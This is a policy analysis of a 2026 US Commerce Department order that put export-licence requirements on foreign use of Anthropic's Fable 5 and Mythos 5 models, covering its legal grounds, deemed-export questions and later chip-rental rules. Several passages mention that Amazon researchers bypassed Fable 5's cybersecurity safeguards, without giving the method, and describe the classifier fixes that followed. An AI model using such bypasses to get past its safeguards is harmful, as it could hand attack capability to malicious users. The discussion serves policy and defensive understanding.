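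Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but about 80 security experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, supported it in a letter to Lutnick, saying that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The government published no tests of its own. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists had a high opinion of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

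But the test measured only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and officials had to worry about what a more skilled attacker might get with the same idea. Anthropic answered that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a minor bypass reaches only this "safety margin" and the dangerous abilities stay blocked. That is a reasonable way to build a filter, but someone who reaches the margin has still learned something about how the filter works. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass did but doesn't settle what it might have led to.

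Officials may also have had other reasons for the order. One told Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) first reported the order, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have fully resolved either concern.

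### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a catch-all control aimed at one company. Officials write privately to an exporter that certain transactions now need a licence, and the requirement applies at once, without a published rule or comment period. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Before the letter's text became public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that such letters often come before a wider public rule, and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

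The letter cited two legal grounds:

- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

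The regulation contains an end-user test, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, so a French schoolteacher who wanted help with a lesson plan fell under the same requirement as a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for extending the requirement to everyone regardless of country or end use.

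A practical argument for the wider scope is that an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country, much as a drone factory can buy motors through a dealer. But the service can also use an American front company, which the order did not cover.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Representative Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies a technology for control. Lutnick's own letter set no end date and left the control in place until the department decided otherwise, so it is hard to justify as an interim control for a case that could not wait.

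### What Anthropic was supposed to be exporting

Both legal grounds assume that something is exported. When a customer in Paris types a question into Fable 5, the model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers and sends back an answer. Rozenshtein listed three things that an export control might cover in such a case.

| What the control covers | What a foreign customer receives | Fit with export rules | Whom it stops |
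|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No part of them | Good | Foreign employees who handle the weights |
| Dangerous outputs | An answer that helps with an attack | Possible for some answers | Foreigners who receive such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Any answer at all | Weak | All foreign users |

The weights fit best because they are the technology itself, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Giving them to a foreign colleague in San Francisco would probably be a *deemed export*, because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule covers an engineer on a work visa, for example, but not a US citizen or permanent resident.

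A control on weights alone would not have affected Fable 5's customers, but it could have kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards away from the model, as Rozenshtein warned. Lutnick removed this problem on 26 June, at least for Mythos 5, by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees.

Controlling the model's outputs would come closer to addressing the government's worry. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and systems for delivering intrusion software are already on the control list. If the model wrote instructions for building such a system, the text might itself be controlled technology, and sending it to a foreigner would clearly release it. Because this rule would cover the payload, it would not affect the French teacher, and it would apply equally to any other company's model that gave the same answer.

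The letter is hard to read this way. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named the models themselves, mentioned no particular outputs and identified no controlled item that they would help to build. Answers nobody has requested don't exist yet, and the department has previously held that potential access to technology is not a release. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that dangerous answers were so likely to get through the filters that only a total ban would work. That argument would depend on the disputed facts about the bypass.

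Anthropic understood the order in the widest sense, as a control on any use of the running model. Several existing rules count against it:

- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued advisory opinions on cloud computing, and companies have relied on them to treat remote use of software as something other than an export.
- When the department revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a person must learn something about the technology for a release to occur. Fable 5's customers never see its weights, design or source code.
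- The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a machine runs. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, and the exclusion applies anyway.
- In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought the power was missing.

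The last point is weaker than the others because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government's best reply is distillation, because a foreign laboratory that trains its own model on Fable 5's answers does receive part of the technology. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this with its models. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, which the rules allow. The comparison is imperfect, since a distiller may get a useful model without recovering the original design. But distillation requires a very large number of questions, so the argument supports action against bulk users and does little to justify cutting off someone who asks three questions a day.

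Some export lawyers thought the order was sound. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, called the government's case persuasive. Export law has long covered intangible technology, and if a bypass might give foreigners hacking abilities, it is cautious to stop the deemed export first and judge the technical merits later. This is a good argument about timing, because nobody can take back knowledge that has left the country. But it holds only if using the model is a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

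It is not clear that other laws would have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers act behind them exempts "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could instead put models above stated technical limits in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then tell from the limits whether it needed a licence.

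Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, said the underlying difficulty is that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology itself does not. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he doubted whether rules made to control things can govern capabilities.

### Which test the department applied

The department published no standard, so the test has to be inferred from what it did to each product.

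| Date | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards | Fable 5, with more safeguards | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence for every foreigner | Licence for every foreigner | The underlying model, however configured |
| 26 June | No licence for listed organisations | Still controlled | End user |
| 30 June | Control lifted | Control lifted after Anthropic improved the safeguards | Configuration, at least for Fable 5 |

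At first the safeguards made no legal difference, and the order treated the two models alike, much as SALT II counted missile silos by type. Sacks's argument supports this approach. On his account, Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards that somebody had already bypassed, so in gun law terms it was "readily convertible". If Anthropic's tests are right, though, the Amazon technique unlocked only one kind of behaviour, which weaker models offered openly, and did not turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5.

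On 26 June Lutnick lifted the controls on the version with fewer safeguards and kept them on the safer one, Fable 5. The government can vet a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure, so it can trust them with a model that has no cybersecurity filter. Fable 5 was meant for the public, whom the government cannot vet, so preventing misuse depended entirely on the filter.

Anthropic then worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for government tests. The department did not explain publicly how much weight it gave each of these. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had mentioned "appropriate safeguards" for Mythos 5's approved users as well as Anthropic's promise to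 work on standards and releases.

The department does not seem to have applied a pure capability test, which would have required similar letters about other models that could do what Fable 5 had done. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to send any. The four members of Congress asked whether officials had measured all models against the same standard. The lack of other letters also fed suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute, though Sacks denied that it was.

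A test based on safeguards has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Safeguards are also harder to monitor than the external box on a converted B-52. Anthropic can loosen a classifier in an afternoon without customers or foreign governments noticing, so officials who rely on it have to keep testing it.

Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its proposal has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The last two resemble the factors that make a gun kit readily convertible. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. That criterion benefits developers,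 because each new release by a competitor makes their own failures look less serious. Fortune (2026) noted that the initial group did not include OpenAI.

### A voluntary system with a secret threshold

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on strong AI models. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Sacks, who had secured that position according to Axios, was soon defending a letter that required a licence for two models.

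The executive order does contain a capability test. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The test measures the ability that officials are worried about, which a limit on training compute does not. But companies cannot plan around the threshold because they are not allowed to see it.

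The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it was still secret a month later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The June letter helps explain that description, because a company that declines a voluntary review now knows that the department may send it a mandatory order.

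### The lawsuit and the rule on rented chips

Anthropic did not challenge the export order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company argued that the department had exceeded its authority under both the export control statute and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction.

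Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so there was no ruling on whether using a model remotely is an export. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

In November the department addressed a related problem, Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

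The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of those chips. Training the example model of 3 × 10^25 operations on that many chips would take about two and a half years at half their peak speed. The limit therefore covers data centres far smaller than those that train the strongest models. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk future restrictions.

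This rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because a chip is a physical object that crosses a border. The department requires a licence to ship one when the end use is remote access. The rule targets the rental of computing power, so it does not settle whether a foreigner who sends a prompt to an American model receives an export.

The same rule formally deleted the control on model weights that the department had stopped enforcing in 2025. The US control list therefore no longer has a dedicated entry for weights, the one part of an AI model that fits export law well.
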